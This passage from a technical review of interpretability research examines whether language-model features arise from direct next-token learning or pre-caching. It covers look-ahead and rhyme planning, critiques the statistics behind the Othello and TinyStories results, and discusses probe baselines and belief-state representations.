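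Even if all the assumptions hold, Q describes the finished model and can differ greatly from the feature's training history. It estimates how strongly later losses would push to restore a missing feature, relative to the next-token loss, if training resumed. In the one-weight network from the section on the three routes, removing $r_1$ after training changes both predictions by 1.4, so Q is 1, using squared error instead of KL divergence. Over the whole training run, however, pre-caching contributed about five times as much as the direct part. This network also breaks the first assumption, because it cannot fit both of its targets. Q also leaves out circuit sharing, which had the largest influence in Othello.

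### Code features at both extremes

Rofin and colleagues dropped the features whose removal changed the predictions by less than 0.05 nats in total, averaged over texts. The remaining 14,565 have values of Q from 0.002 to 13,711. A feature for the article "An" has a Q of 0.011, which makes sense because the article mainly restricts the next word. A feature for terms related to poverty has a Q of 0.663. The features with the highest and lowest values both concern code. The highest is for class and method definitions, and the lowest is for HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets.

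This pattern holds more generally. Rofin and colleagues separated formal features, which relate to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure, from the rest. They fitted a log-normal distribution to Q in each group, meaning that the logarithm of Q follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of this logarithm was 1.63 ± 0.03 for the formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the others. One standard deviation therefore multiplies or divides Q by 5.1 for formal features and by 3.4 for the others, and formal features are much more common at both very high and very low values of Q.

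They suggest that formal text needs pre-caching because the model has to imitate a computational device, such as a parser that tracks a program's structure. This would explain why formal features are common at the high end, but not why they are also so common at the low end.

Small denominators are another possible explanation. The filter applies to a feature's total effect, so a feature can pass it with almost no effect on the next prediction. If removing the top-scoring feature changed the predictions by one nat in total, a ratio of 13,711 would mean a change of 0.00007 nats in the next prediction. Averaging the ratio over texts can inflate it further. If nine texts give a ratio of 0.5 and a tenth gives 10,000, the average is about 1,000.

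Code may be especially likely to produce extreme ratios because much of it is predictable. Removing a feature barely changes the prediction of a token that is almost certain, so Q is high when the next token is almost certain and low when the later tokens are. Predictability could therefore push code features to both extremes even if the model learned them in the same way as other features. One could test this by comparing formal and other features at positions where the model is equally uncertain about the next token, and by excluding texts in which the denominator is tiny.

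The grouping is also uncertain because language models did all of it. GPT-4o mini wrote a description of each feature, and GPT-4.1 nano judged from the description alone whether the feature was related to code or mathematics, or to "syntax or text structure". The syntax category is broad enough to include a feature for articles before nouns.

A steering experiment tests features without relying on their descriptions. Rofin and colleagues added ten times a feature's direction to the residual stream at every position while Gemma generated 64 short texts without a prompt. They then counted punctuation marks and had another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judge which texts were code. Steering with high-Q features produced more code and punctuation than average, but steering with low-Q features did not. This supports the connection between high Q and code, although it does not test whether a high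 Q comes from pre-caching.

The features in the same experiment can also be grouped by what they make the model write. The standard deviation was 1.48 for features that produced more code than the median and 1.43 for the rest, a difference of only 0.05. When the features were split by punctuation instead, the standard deviations were 1.52 and 1.35. The difference was larger, at 0.40, when a language model sorted the features by their descriptions.

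### The look-ahead test

Researchers can often predict tokens beyond the next one from a language model's residual stream. If pre-caching is the reason, the features with high Q should contribute most to these predictions. To test this, Rofin and colleagues used ordinary text to train a linear map that turns the residual stream at one position into a vector from which Gemma's output layer can predict a later token. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions that the map relies on most, and measured how close each feature's direction is to them.

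Rofin and colleagues found a negative correlation with Q at every distance they tried, up to five tokens ahead. The features that contribute most to look-ahead are therefore the ones that mainly affect the next prediction. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, that later tokens are predictable because neighbouring predictions need similar features. On their reading, look-ahead does not come from implicit planning.

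If look-ahead is a by-product of predicting the next token, it should also fade quickly with distance, and in ordinary text it does. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes on three large open models and found that the probes' predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses based on word frequency. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similarly steep decline in Llama and Qwen models on a random generation task. However, look-ahead depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths through graphs also encoded a good deal about later nodes on the path. An average over ordinary text could hide such planning.

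We might also expect the negative correlation if pre-caching is common but serves a different purpose. An induction head's record of the preceding token is, on its own, little help in predicting any later token, so a linear map would gain little from using it. The title of this part of the paper describes pre-caching and look-ahead as separate phenomena, which fits this interpretation better than a general conclusion in favour of breadcrumbs.

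How often a feature occurs might matter too. The linear map is trained to lower its average error, and fitting a feature that is active only in class definitions barely lowers it. If features with high Q tend to be rarer, they could match the map poorly for that reason alone. Comparing features that are active equally often would settle this.

### Planning that helps predict the next token

A model can also prepare for a later word because the next token depends on it, as the larger Qwen-3 models do when they choose between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the same choice in three models with one to three billion parameters. In the late layers, at the position where the model chooses the article, a linear map's top five guesses included the coming word about 90% of the time. When Kim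 and Lee changed the component that indicates whether this word starts with a vowel sound, the article switched in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layer. They only used texts in which the model's top predictions for both words were correct, so the figures don't show how often models look ahead successfully.

Hanna and Ameisen tested in Qwen-3 models whether the intervention raised the score of "an" directly, without involving the noun. They strengthened the features for the planned noun while holding all other features fixed, and the effect on the article was much weaker than when the other features could change. The features for the planned noun therefore affect the article largely through other features, including some that promote the right article.

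Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce the planned word and also shapes the words before it. Such a plan must affect earlier predictions, often including the next one. A feature for the coming noun may therefore have a low Q and still match the look-ahead map closely, which is the pattern in Gemma. The test by Rofin and colleagues is thus evidence against look-ahead coming mainly from features with no immediate use, but it can't rule out planning.

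*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence of planning in the same model, Gemma 2 2B. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote a particular future token. They counted this as planning only if suppressing the feature changed the next token and at least one token in between, and removed the future token from the output. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Before it wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature already promoted the "1" that selects the second element. When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never wrote the "1".

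Of 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version solved, 13 were classified as planning and 11 as improvisation, and the other 36 could not be classified. Some features that passed both tests promoted mostly unrelated tokens, so suppressing them may have disrupted more than a plan. These features all affect the next token, but nobody has reported their Q. A low Q would confirm that Q can classify planning as direct.

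### Rhymes

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the rhyme comes at the end of the second line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for candidate rhymes at the line break, before it writes the second line. When they injected a different word at the line break, the second line ended with that word 70% of the time across 25 poems. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

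Smaller models mostly seem not to plan rhymes in advance. Nainani and colleagues found no planning when Gemma 2 2B completed the same couplet. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B, and found no sign of a rhyme plan at the line break. In the broadest test, he replaced the entire residual stream at the line break with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

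Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach the opposite conclusion from 23 open models, starting at one billion parameters and including Gemma 2. They changed the residual stream at the end of the first line and found that both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. They also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the second line had prepared for it. (The topic of the first line could have a similar effect, if it makes certain rhyming words more likely.)

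Much of the disagreement may come from where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues got consistent results by changing the last word of the first line, whose sound the model can retrieve whenever it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui tested this word and the line break separately, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect the upcoming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the residual stream at the line break produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of lines. In the other models, the replacement had almost no effect at the line break but a strong effect at the first line's last word.

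Most of these models therefore keep the sound of a word where they read it and retrieve it later, so they don't need to prepare the rhyme at the line break. Gemma-3-27B carries the rhyme forward to the line break, but Ma and Rui measured only how replacing it affected the end of the line. If replacing it also changes the first words of the line, the stored rhyme helps with immediate predictions, and direct learning could have produced it. If those words stay the same, pre-caching is the more likely source.

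## How strong the statistical evidence is

The main claims about useful and useless features rest on differences between averages, which both main papers describe as statistically significant. Rofin and colleagues use the term for their finding that the direct part of the gradient causes the bias towards the next-token partition, and Vafa and colleagues use it for the gap between boards with the same legal moves and boards with different ones. A significance test estimates how much a result would vary if researchers repeated some part of the experiment. In both Othello experiments, that part does not include the original training run, so the tests don't measure how much the results depend on the seed.

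### Intervals, pairs and units of repetition

Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval by a method that would capture the true average in 95% of repetitions. If $n$ independent measurements have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. We can therefore recover the standard error from a published interval by dividing half its width by 1.96. To compare two averages, we divide their difference by its own standard error:

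$$z = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\rho\, SE_1 SE_2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two averages, which is zero if they are independent. If there is no real difference, $z$ falls outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. In a paired comparison, both averages come from the same networks or the same boards, so they tend to rise and fall together. This makes $\rho$ positive and the difference more precise.

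The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares pairs without assuming that their differences follow a bell curve. It ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For the differences 3, −1, 2 and 5, the ranks are 3, 1, 2 and 4, so the sum is 9 out of a possible 10. If each sign were a coin toss, two of the 16 combinations of signs would give a sum of 9 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

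All these calculations assume that the measurements are independent. If we measure the heights of ten people 100 times each, we have 1,000 numbers but still know about only ten people. With $m$ measurements per person and an average correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ measurements are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The claim that gradient descent favours useful features is about training runs in general, so experiments should repeat the whole training run. Results can vary far more between runs than within one. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) trained language models under 25 conditions, with three seeds each, and scored which way each model leaned on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores differed by more than 0.3 between seeds in 13 conditions, and in eight, models trained from different seeds leaned in opposite directions. The largest difference was 0.879, although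 the standard error within a single network was only 0.025.

A statistically significant difference can also be tiny. In the Gemma steering experiment, the spread of log Q differed by 0.05 between features that produced more code and those that produced less. This difference has a $z$ of 2.8 because thousands of features make the standard errors small.

### The Othello influence scores

The interval for direct influence on useful squares starts at 2.85, and the interval for useless squares ends at 2.74. The evidence for a difference is stronger than this small gap suggests, because two equally wide intervals that just touch already correspond to a $z$ of about 2.8. Rofin and colleagues do not publish $z$-values for these comparisons, but their intervals imply the values below if the scores are roughly normal and the two kinds of square are independent.

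| Part | Useful minus useless | Standard error | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | +8.59 | 3.08 | 2.8 |
| Pre-cached | −2.47 | 0.93 | −2.7 |
| Shared | +2.22 | 2.65 | 0.8 |
| Combined | +8.35 | 2.28 | 3.7 |

For direct influence, the half-widths of 4.77 and 3.72 give standard errors of 2.43 and 1.90, so the standard error of the difference is 3.08. On these assumptions, the gap in direct influence is clear, and so is the smaller, opposite gap in pre-caching.

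However, to show that the bias comes from the direct part *rather than* the shared part, we must compare the two gaps. They differ by 6.37, with a standard error of 4.06 if they are independent, so $z$ is only 1.6. The shared gap could be anywhere from about −3 to +7, so circuit sharing could still contribute substantially.

The published intervals also suggest that the parts are not independent. If they were independent, the standard error of the combined score for useful squares would be 3.2, but it is 1.8, so where one part scores high, another must tend to score low. If this is mostly a trade-off between the direct and shared parts, the $z$ for the difference between their gaps falls to about 1.2. Pairing the scores could raise $z$ again, because each square and move has a score for both useful and useless boards. Rofin and colleagues could check this without further training by subtracting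 the shared gap from the direct gap for each square and move, then averaging the results.

Even the $z$ of 2.8 for the direct part depends on how many of the measurements are independent. The 224 combinations of square and move in each layer all come from the same weights. One move can flip several neighbouring squares, and a disc's colour at move 20 often determines its colour at move 24. If the effective number of measurements is less than half of what the intervals assume, $z$ drops below 1.96.

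This experiment had one seed, so we can't use its intervals to estimate how much the gap would change in another run. The scores are a useful case study of that run, but they don't yet provide a statistical test of what gradient descent usually does.

The same limit applies to the gap in readout. Probes decode useful squares better in all six layers, but these six results are not independent, because each layer takes the residual stream from the layer below as its input.

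The measure of readout might also contribute to the gap. Rofin and colleagues score probes by Pearson correlation, which depends on how varied the labels are as well as on how accurate the probe is. Suppose a probe's reading is the true label, 1 or −1, plus a random error with variance 1. The correlation is 0.71 if half the discs belong to each player, but 0.62 if 80% belong to one player, even though the errors are the same. Useless discs could therefore look harder to read just because more of them belong to one player. An accuracy score that weights both colours equally would avoid this problem.

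### The TinyStories p-values

In the TinyStories experiment, which used ten seeds, Rofin and colleagues ran one-sided Wilcoxon tests comparing direct and pre-cached influence for three types of feature in four layers. The p-values go as low as $1.1 \times 10^{-80}$. Ten pairs cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/1024, so the tests must have used far more pairs than there were seeds.

We can work out the number of pairs from the published figures. If there is no real difference, the rank sum for $n$ pairs has mean $n(n+1)/4$ and variance $n(n+1)(2n+1)/24$. For the story position in layer 1, the rank sum is 4,080. If $n = 100$, the mean is 2,525 and the standard deviation is 290.8, so $z$ is 5.35 and the p-value is $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$, as published. The other p-values match 1,100 pairs for parts of speech and 900 for grammatical relations. Ten seeds and ten positions make 100 pairs per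 feature, so these totals would mean 11 parts of speech and nine relations, but the paper's description of the experiment lists ten of each.

The test therefore treats neighbouring positions and different tags in the same network as independent. But neighbouring positions share the same weights and much of the same context, and the tags depend on one another because a word labelled as a noun can't also be labelled as a verb.

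Twelve tests also give twelve chances of a false positive. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying every p-value by 12. Eleven of the twelve p-values stay below 0.05 after the correction, if we accept the assumption that the pairs are independent. The exception is the story position in layer 4, where the p-value rises from 0.049 to 0.59.

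The next table gives two numbers for each result. The first is the direct part's percentage share of the rank total, where 50% means no difference. The second is the highest average correlation between pairs from the same network at which the result remains significant in a two-sided test with the correction.

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 59%, 0.02 | 64%, 0.06 | 62%, 0.04 | 75%, 0.22 |
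| Grammatical relations | 66%, 0.09 | 73%, 0.19 | 74%, 0.21 | 87%, 0.48 |
| Story position | 81%, 0.28 | 20%, 0.25 | 26%, 0.13 | 60%, none |

These limits are slightly generous, because they use a normal approximation that is too optimistic for ten networks. The result for grammatical relations in layer 4 is fairly secure. A correlation of just 0.02 would make the result for parts of speech in layer 1 non-significant. The pre-cached lead for the story position in layers 2 and 3 is also uncertain, because each network contributes ten neighbouring measurements of a single feature, and their correlation could easily exceed 0.25.

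A better test would average all the measurements within each network and compare the ten averages. If the difference had the same sign in all ten networks, the two-sided p-value would be 2/1024, or 0.023 after correction for twelve tests. The result would still be significant if one network had the opposite sign, but only if its difference were the smallest of the ten. Ten seeds are therefore enough to establish these results, but Rofin and colleagues do not publish the per-seed values needed to check them.

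The blocking experiments provide stronger evidence because they compare separately trained networks. On TinyStories, myopic networks had a loss of 3.29 ± 0.02, compared with 2.53 ± 0.10 for ordinary networks. The difference is about 24 standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations between seeds, and more than seven if they are standard errors. On Conditioned Majority, ordinary networks scored 0.99 ± 0.02 and myopic ones 0.76 ± 0.01, a difference of about 33 or ten standard errors, respectively.

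A non-significant difference in the syntax probes' performance does not show that myopic training hardly affects it. To support that finding, Rofin and colleagues would need to decide how large a loss in performance would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes a loss of that size.

### The gap in the fine-tuning test

Vafa and colleagues report that, for every network, pairs of states with the same legal moves receive different answers less often than pairs with different legal moves. They call all the gaps significant but do not name a test. Their table gives a figure in brackets after each score, also without a definition. If these are standard errors, an unpaired comparison gives the following:

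| Network | Lattice gap | $z$ | Othello gap | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.104 | 1.9 | 0.277 | 7.2 |
| LSTM | 0.079 | 1.3 | 0.091 | 1.9 |
| Transformer | 0.084 | 1.6 | 0.167 | 3.6 |
| Mamba | 0.169 | 3.2 | 0.244 | 6.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.142 | 2.7 | 0.141 | 3.3 |

Only six of the ten gaps are significant on this calculation, and the transformer's gap on the lattice is not one of them. But both scores come from the same 100 fine-tuned copies of each network, so a paired comparison is appropriate. A copy that gives almost every sequence the same answer lowers both scores, so the two are probably positively correlated. The transformer's lattice gap is significant if the correlation is above 0.33, and all ten gaps are significant if it is above about 0.62. The claim is therefore plausible, and Vafa and colleagues could confirm it by calculating the gap for each copy.

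Even with pairing, the 100 copies repeat only the fine-tuning, with different labels and examples, because they all start from the same pretrained network. Agreement between architectures is better evidence that the gap is general. Vafa and colleagues trained the five networks separately, and the gap has the same sign in all of them. If either sign is equally likely, the chance that all five gaps have that sign in one world is 1 in 32.

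That agreement still doesn't show that next-token training causes the gap, because untrained networks might have one too. The test should be on the difference between the trained network's gap and the untrained network's, which requires the divided scores for both.

The link between inductive bias scores and transfer to new tasks is weaker still. With ten networks, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 in size to be significant, and the correlation for majority tiles is smaller than that. Removing the untrained RNN leaves nine networks and raises the threshold to 0.67, which none of the three correlations reaches. The data don't show whether networks with better scores transfer better or worse.

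### Untrained networks as a baseline

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that probes can produce false discoveries. Even in a language model with random weights, a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a similar false discovery in a 2009 experiment, in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

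The remedy it proposes is to repeat the whole analysis on $B$ networks with random weights. If $b$ of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is 0.0099.

The choice of baseline made a large difference for BERT, a pretrained language model. Every layer predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, so the probe's accuracy on the other layers is not evidence of anything the network learned to compute. Those layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already available in the encoding of each word.

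Researchers could test the readout gap in OthelloGPT the same way, by fitting probes to untrained networks and measuring the gap between useful and useless squares in each. If useless discs are harder to read because they have flipped more often, or because of the balance of colours, untrained networks might show a gap too. The test needs no extra training apart from the probes, but it needs at least 119 untrained networks to reach significance in all six layers after a Bonferroni correction. It would still compare them with only one trained network, so it can't replace more training seeds.

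The influence scores need a different baseline, because an untrained network has no training run to trace. Researchers could randomly relabel which boards count as useful, keeping the square, move and number of flips the same. If the real labels gave a much larger direct gap than the random ones, those three factors could not explain the larger gap.

### Control tasks and position controls

A probe might also do well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

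A linear probe trained to identify parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as the probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because probes can identify each word more easily from that layer.

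A control task would also reveal how much of the syntax probes' accuracy on the TinyStories networks comes from recognising the current word.

For probes that predict a number, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times and reports how much smaller the error on the real targets is than the average error on the shuffled ones. For example, an error of 0.2 on the real targets and 0.8 on the shuffled ones is a reduction of 75%. This method would suit a probe that predicts story position.

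A probe can have low selectivity without being too powerful. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe got 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The random label depends only on the word, so a representation that identifies the word already contains what a probe needs to look up the label. Control tasks therefore work best alongside comparisons with untrained networks.

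A probe could also succeed by relying on a state's position in the sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this with two controls. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, so they were using information other than position.

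Rofin and colleagues fit a separate probe at each position, which prevents this shortcut. The fine-tuning test on Othello allows it, because the two sequences in most pairs differ in length. Comparing only sequences of equal length would show how much of the gap remains between boards with the same legal moves and boards with different ones.

Random controls can be unreliable. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compares disabling selected attention heads with disabling randomly chosen ones, and repeats the random choice with eight more seeds. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point, so the original seed was representative. In Pythia 1B, most of the apparent effect came from the choice of seed. The paper recommends using at least five seeds when a random control has a large or unexpected effect.

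### Designs that repeat the training run

More squares or positions cannot make up for a lack of training runs. We can see this by writing the direct gap for seed $s$, square $q$ and move $t$ as a mixed-effects model, which gives each source of variation its own term:

$$y_{s,q,t} = \beta + a_s + b_q + c_t + e_{s,q,t}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average gap, $a_s$, $b_q$ and $c_t$ are the deviations for each seed, square and move, and $e_{s,q,t}$ is the remaining noise. With $S$ seeds, $Q$ squares and $T$ moves, the variance of the estimated average is approximately

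$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{Q} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SQT}$$

Only more seeds reduce the first term. Suppose $\sigma_a$, the standard deviation of the gap across seeds, is 5. With one seed, the standard error is at least 5 however many squares we measure, so an average gap of 8.6 has a $z$ of at most 1.7. With ten seeds, this part of the standard error falls to 1.6. We can't estimate $\sigma_a$ from a single run, so the intervals can't include it.

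Resampling by seed is simpler. Researchers with ten networks draw ten at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the measurements from each chosen network together. They calculate the average, then repeat the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages is a confidence interval that includes variation between networks, although ten networks give only a rough estimate of that variation.

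*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the seed as the unit of analysis throughout. It averages each seed's results over the checkpoints in a phase of training, then compares conditions that share a seed. The p-value is the fraction of all possible sign combinations for the differences that give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one. With six seeds whose differences all have the same sign, the two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. The test is exact if the differences would be symmetric around zero without a real effect.

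*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses variation between seeds as its baseline. Supervised fine-tuning changed the relations between a network's features by an amount about 15 to 20 standard deviations outside this variation. Effects inside a network can therefore be large enough to stand out from differences between runs.

For a handful of planned tests, the Holm correction is less strict than multiplying every p-value by the number of tests. With three tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, and stops at the first result that is not significant. Seven Othello seeds would be enough to establish three effects under this correction if all seven showed each effect.

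Testing thousands of features requires a different standard. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among reported discoveries. It reports 129 features at a rate of 10%, so about 13 of them could be false on average. A similar method would suit any attempt to trace where all the features in a sparse autoencoder come from.

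Researchers could also publish their predictions before training, as the forum study did for its mazes and web logs. For Othello, they would choose the squares, moves and layers in advance and predict that the direct gap is larger than the shared gap. They could also predict that seeds with a larger direct gap have a larger readout gap, which should be true if the direct part causes the difference in readout. Testing this requires more than one run, and with 20 seeds, a correlation above 0.44 would be significant.

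## How features are arranged inside the model

If training builds useful features more strongly than useless ones, the difference should be visible in where they appear in the residual stream. In the six-layer OthelloGPT studied by Rofin and colleagues, linear probes recover the state of useful squares more accurately than that of useless ones after every layer, and the gap widens towards the output. They think the most likely reason is that the deepest layers depend more on direct learning.

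### Why the gap widens towards the output

Later positions can read what a layer writes only in the layers that follow it. Few layers follow those near the output, so pre-caching has less scope there and direct learning should matter relatively more.

Kim's language models with separate stacks for storage and prediction support this reading indirectly. The storage stack kept the previous token readable up to its top layer, unlike an ordinary transformer, and never became good at predicting the next one. A next-token probe on its top layer had a loss of 4.8 to 5.4 nats, close to the 5.24 that word-pair frequencies alone achieve. At the top of the prediction stack, the loss was 3.5 to 3.7. The later storage layers also mattered most. In one model, letting the prediction stack read only the earliest storage layers raised the loss 2.5 to 5.4 times as much as letting it read only the latest. Information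 that doesn't help predict the next token therefore fades in layers that also have to produce a prediction, rather than through depth alone.

The Othello gap could also widen for other reasons, such as probes being more accurate in later layers overall. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* reports that probes on the standard OthelloGPT reach 99% accuracy only from about the middle of the network. If a probe scored 0.40 on useful squares and 0.32 on useless ones after the first layer, and 0.90 and 0.72 after the last, the gap would grow from 0.08 to 0.18, even though useless squares scored 80% as much as useful ones at both layers.

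A probe may also infer a disc's owner from the legal moves that the later layers work out, rather than from a representation of the disc itself. If a move is legal only because of a line through a certain disc, a layer that represents the move as legal also reveals who owns that disc. This helps the probe on the same discs that are useful for predicting legal moves. To check for this, researchers could give a baseline probe the true list of legal moves and measure how much adding the residual stream improves its accuracy.

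The gap also doesn't show whether later layers lose information about useless squares or just add more about useful ones. Information lost near the output can't fully explain the gap, because it is already there after the first layer. To learn more, one would need to track the two scores separately across layers.

### Belief states

Researchers can calculate everything an ideal predictor of a small artificial process should keep track of, but Othello has too many possible games for this. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of this calculation for small processes with what transformers learn.

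Their data come from hidden Markov models. Such a process has a few hidden states, moves between them at random and emits a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens. The observer's *belief state* is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief and the next token is $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

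where entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the process, starting in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

One example process repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit" forever. Its three hidden states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, are named for what comes next. An observer who starts without knowing the place in the pattern gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 0, the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to it being the fixed 0, which leads to $S_1$, and 1/3 to it being the random bit, which leads to $S_0$. If the next token is 1, only $S_1$ could have produced it, so the observer knows that the random bit comes next.

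| Tokens seen | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after that, so the differences between them are NTP-useless at that point, like the difference between cells 2 and 3 of the five-cell world.

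A recurrent network provably has to keep such differences in its memory. The proof does not cover transformers, because they can access earlier tokens again. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a transformer's layers at each position together hold the whole belief state.

### Which layers keep the useless distinctions

The first experiment used a transformer trained on a process with three hidden states, in which beliefs about the hidden state and next-token predictions vary together. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted, and a linear map recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream.

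Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. The linear map failed on every single layer, including the final one, and worked only when Shai and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector. In that combined representation, distances between beliefs matched the true distances closely ($R^2$ = 0.95) and matched the differences in next-token predictions much less well ($R^2$ = 0.31).

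A longer vector makes a good fit easier because it gives the linear map several times as many numbers. But the fit improved as the network's loss fell, so the extra numbers can't fully explain it. The task also doesn't force a network to represent the beliefs linearly. The paper cites a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly without doing so.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports a tidier arrangement. Small transformers see up to eight moves of a walker on a grid and predict its next step. The walker takes 20 random steps and must finish at a fixed point. Its position and the time determine the odds of every possible future, but predicting the next step often requires less information. In one version, obstacles leave only "up" and "down" open from three different cells, and both moves are equally likely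 from each, so a model doesn't need to tell the three cells apart to predict the next step.

Right after the first attention step, the residual stream represented them differently anyway. A linear map from three numbers (the average displacement in each direction and the logarithm of the time) explained 86% to 99% of the variance in the network's vectors there. The rest of the layer, which works on each position separately, then turned these coordinates into the odds of the next step. This made the coordinates much harder to read, most of all in the version with obstacles.

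The attention head spreads its weight evenly over the moves so far and averages their codes. After "right, right, up", the average displacement is 2/3 to the right and 1/3 up. Together with the number of moves, this gives the position.

Some of these transformers had only one layer, so no attention head could read what the first attention step wrote, and pre-caching cannot explain the position's presence. The network needs the position to predict the next step from most cells, and the same averaging supplies it in the three cells where it doesn't affect the prediction. This is circuit sharing between situations as well as between places in the sequence. It also offers another explanation for the depth pattern, in which early layers hold the general description because it takes little computation, and later layers reduce it to what the prediction requires.

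The arrangement depends on the architecture. The same study trained 60 recurrent networks, which predicted equally well. Linear probes could recover the position from their memory too, but the coordinates were mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage.

### Separate directions for separate parts

The belief-state group later studied how a network arranges several hidden processes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single token, one of 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the data marked which part of a token came from which process.

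The belief about each of the five processes has three components that vary in two dimensions. A network that tracked every combination of hidden states would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need $5 \times 2 = 10$. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the residual stream, and the directions for different processes were almost perpendicular. Results were similar in networks with 480 numbers per vector, well above the 242 needed to track every combination.

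They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes the beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking them separately loses information that would help predict the next token. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. With more noise, the representations later expanded to include the lost information. Early in training, then, the networks used the simpler arrangement even though it left out useful features.

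In these experiments, the belief about each process determines the odds of its next output, so all five beliefs are useful for prediction. The results show how a network separates useful features, but they do not show whether it also gives useless features their own directions.

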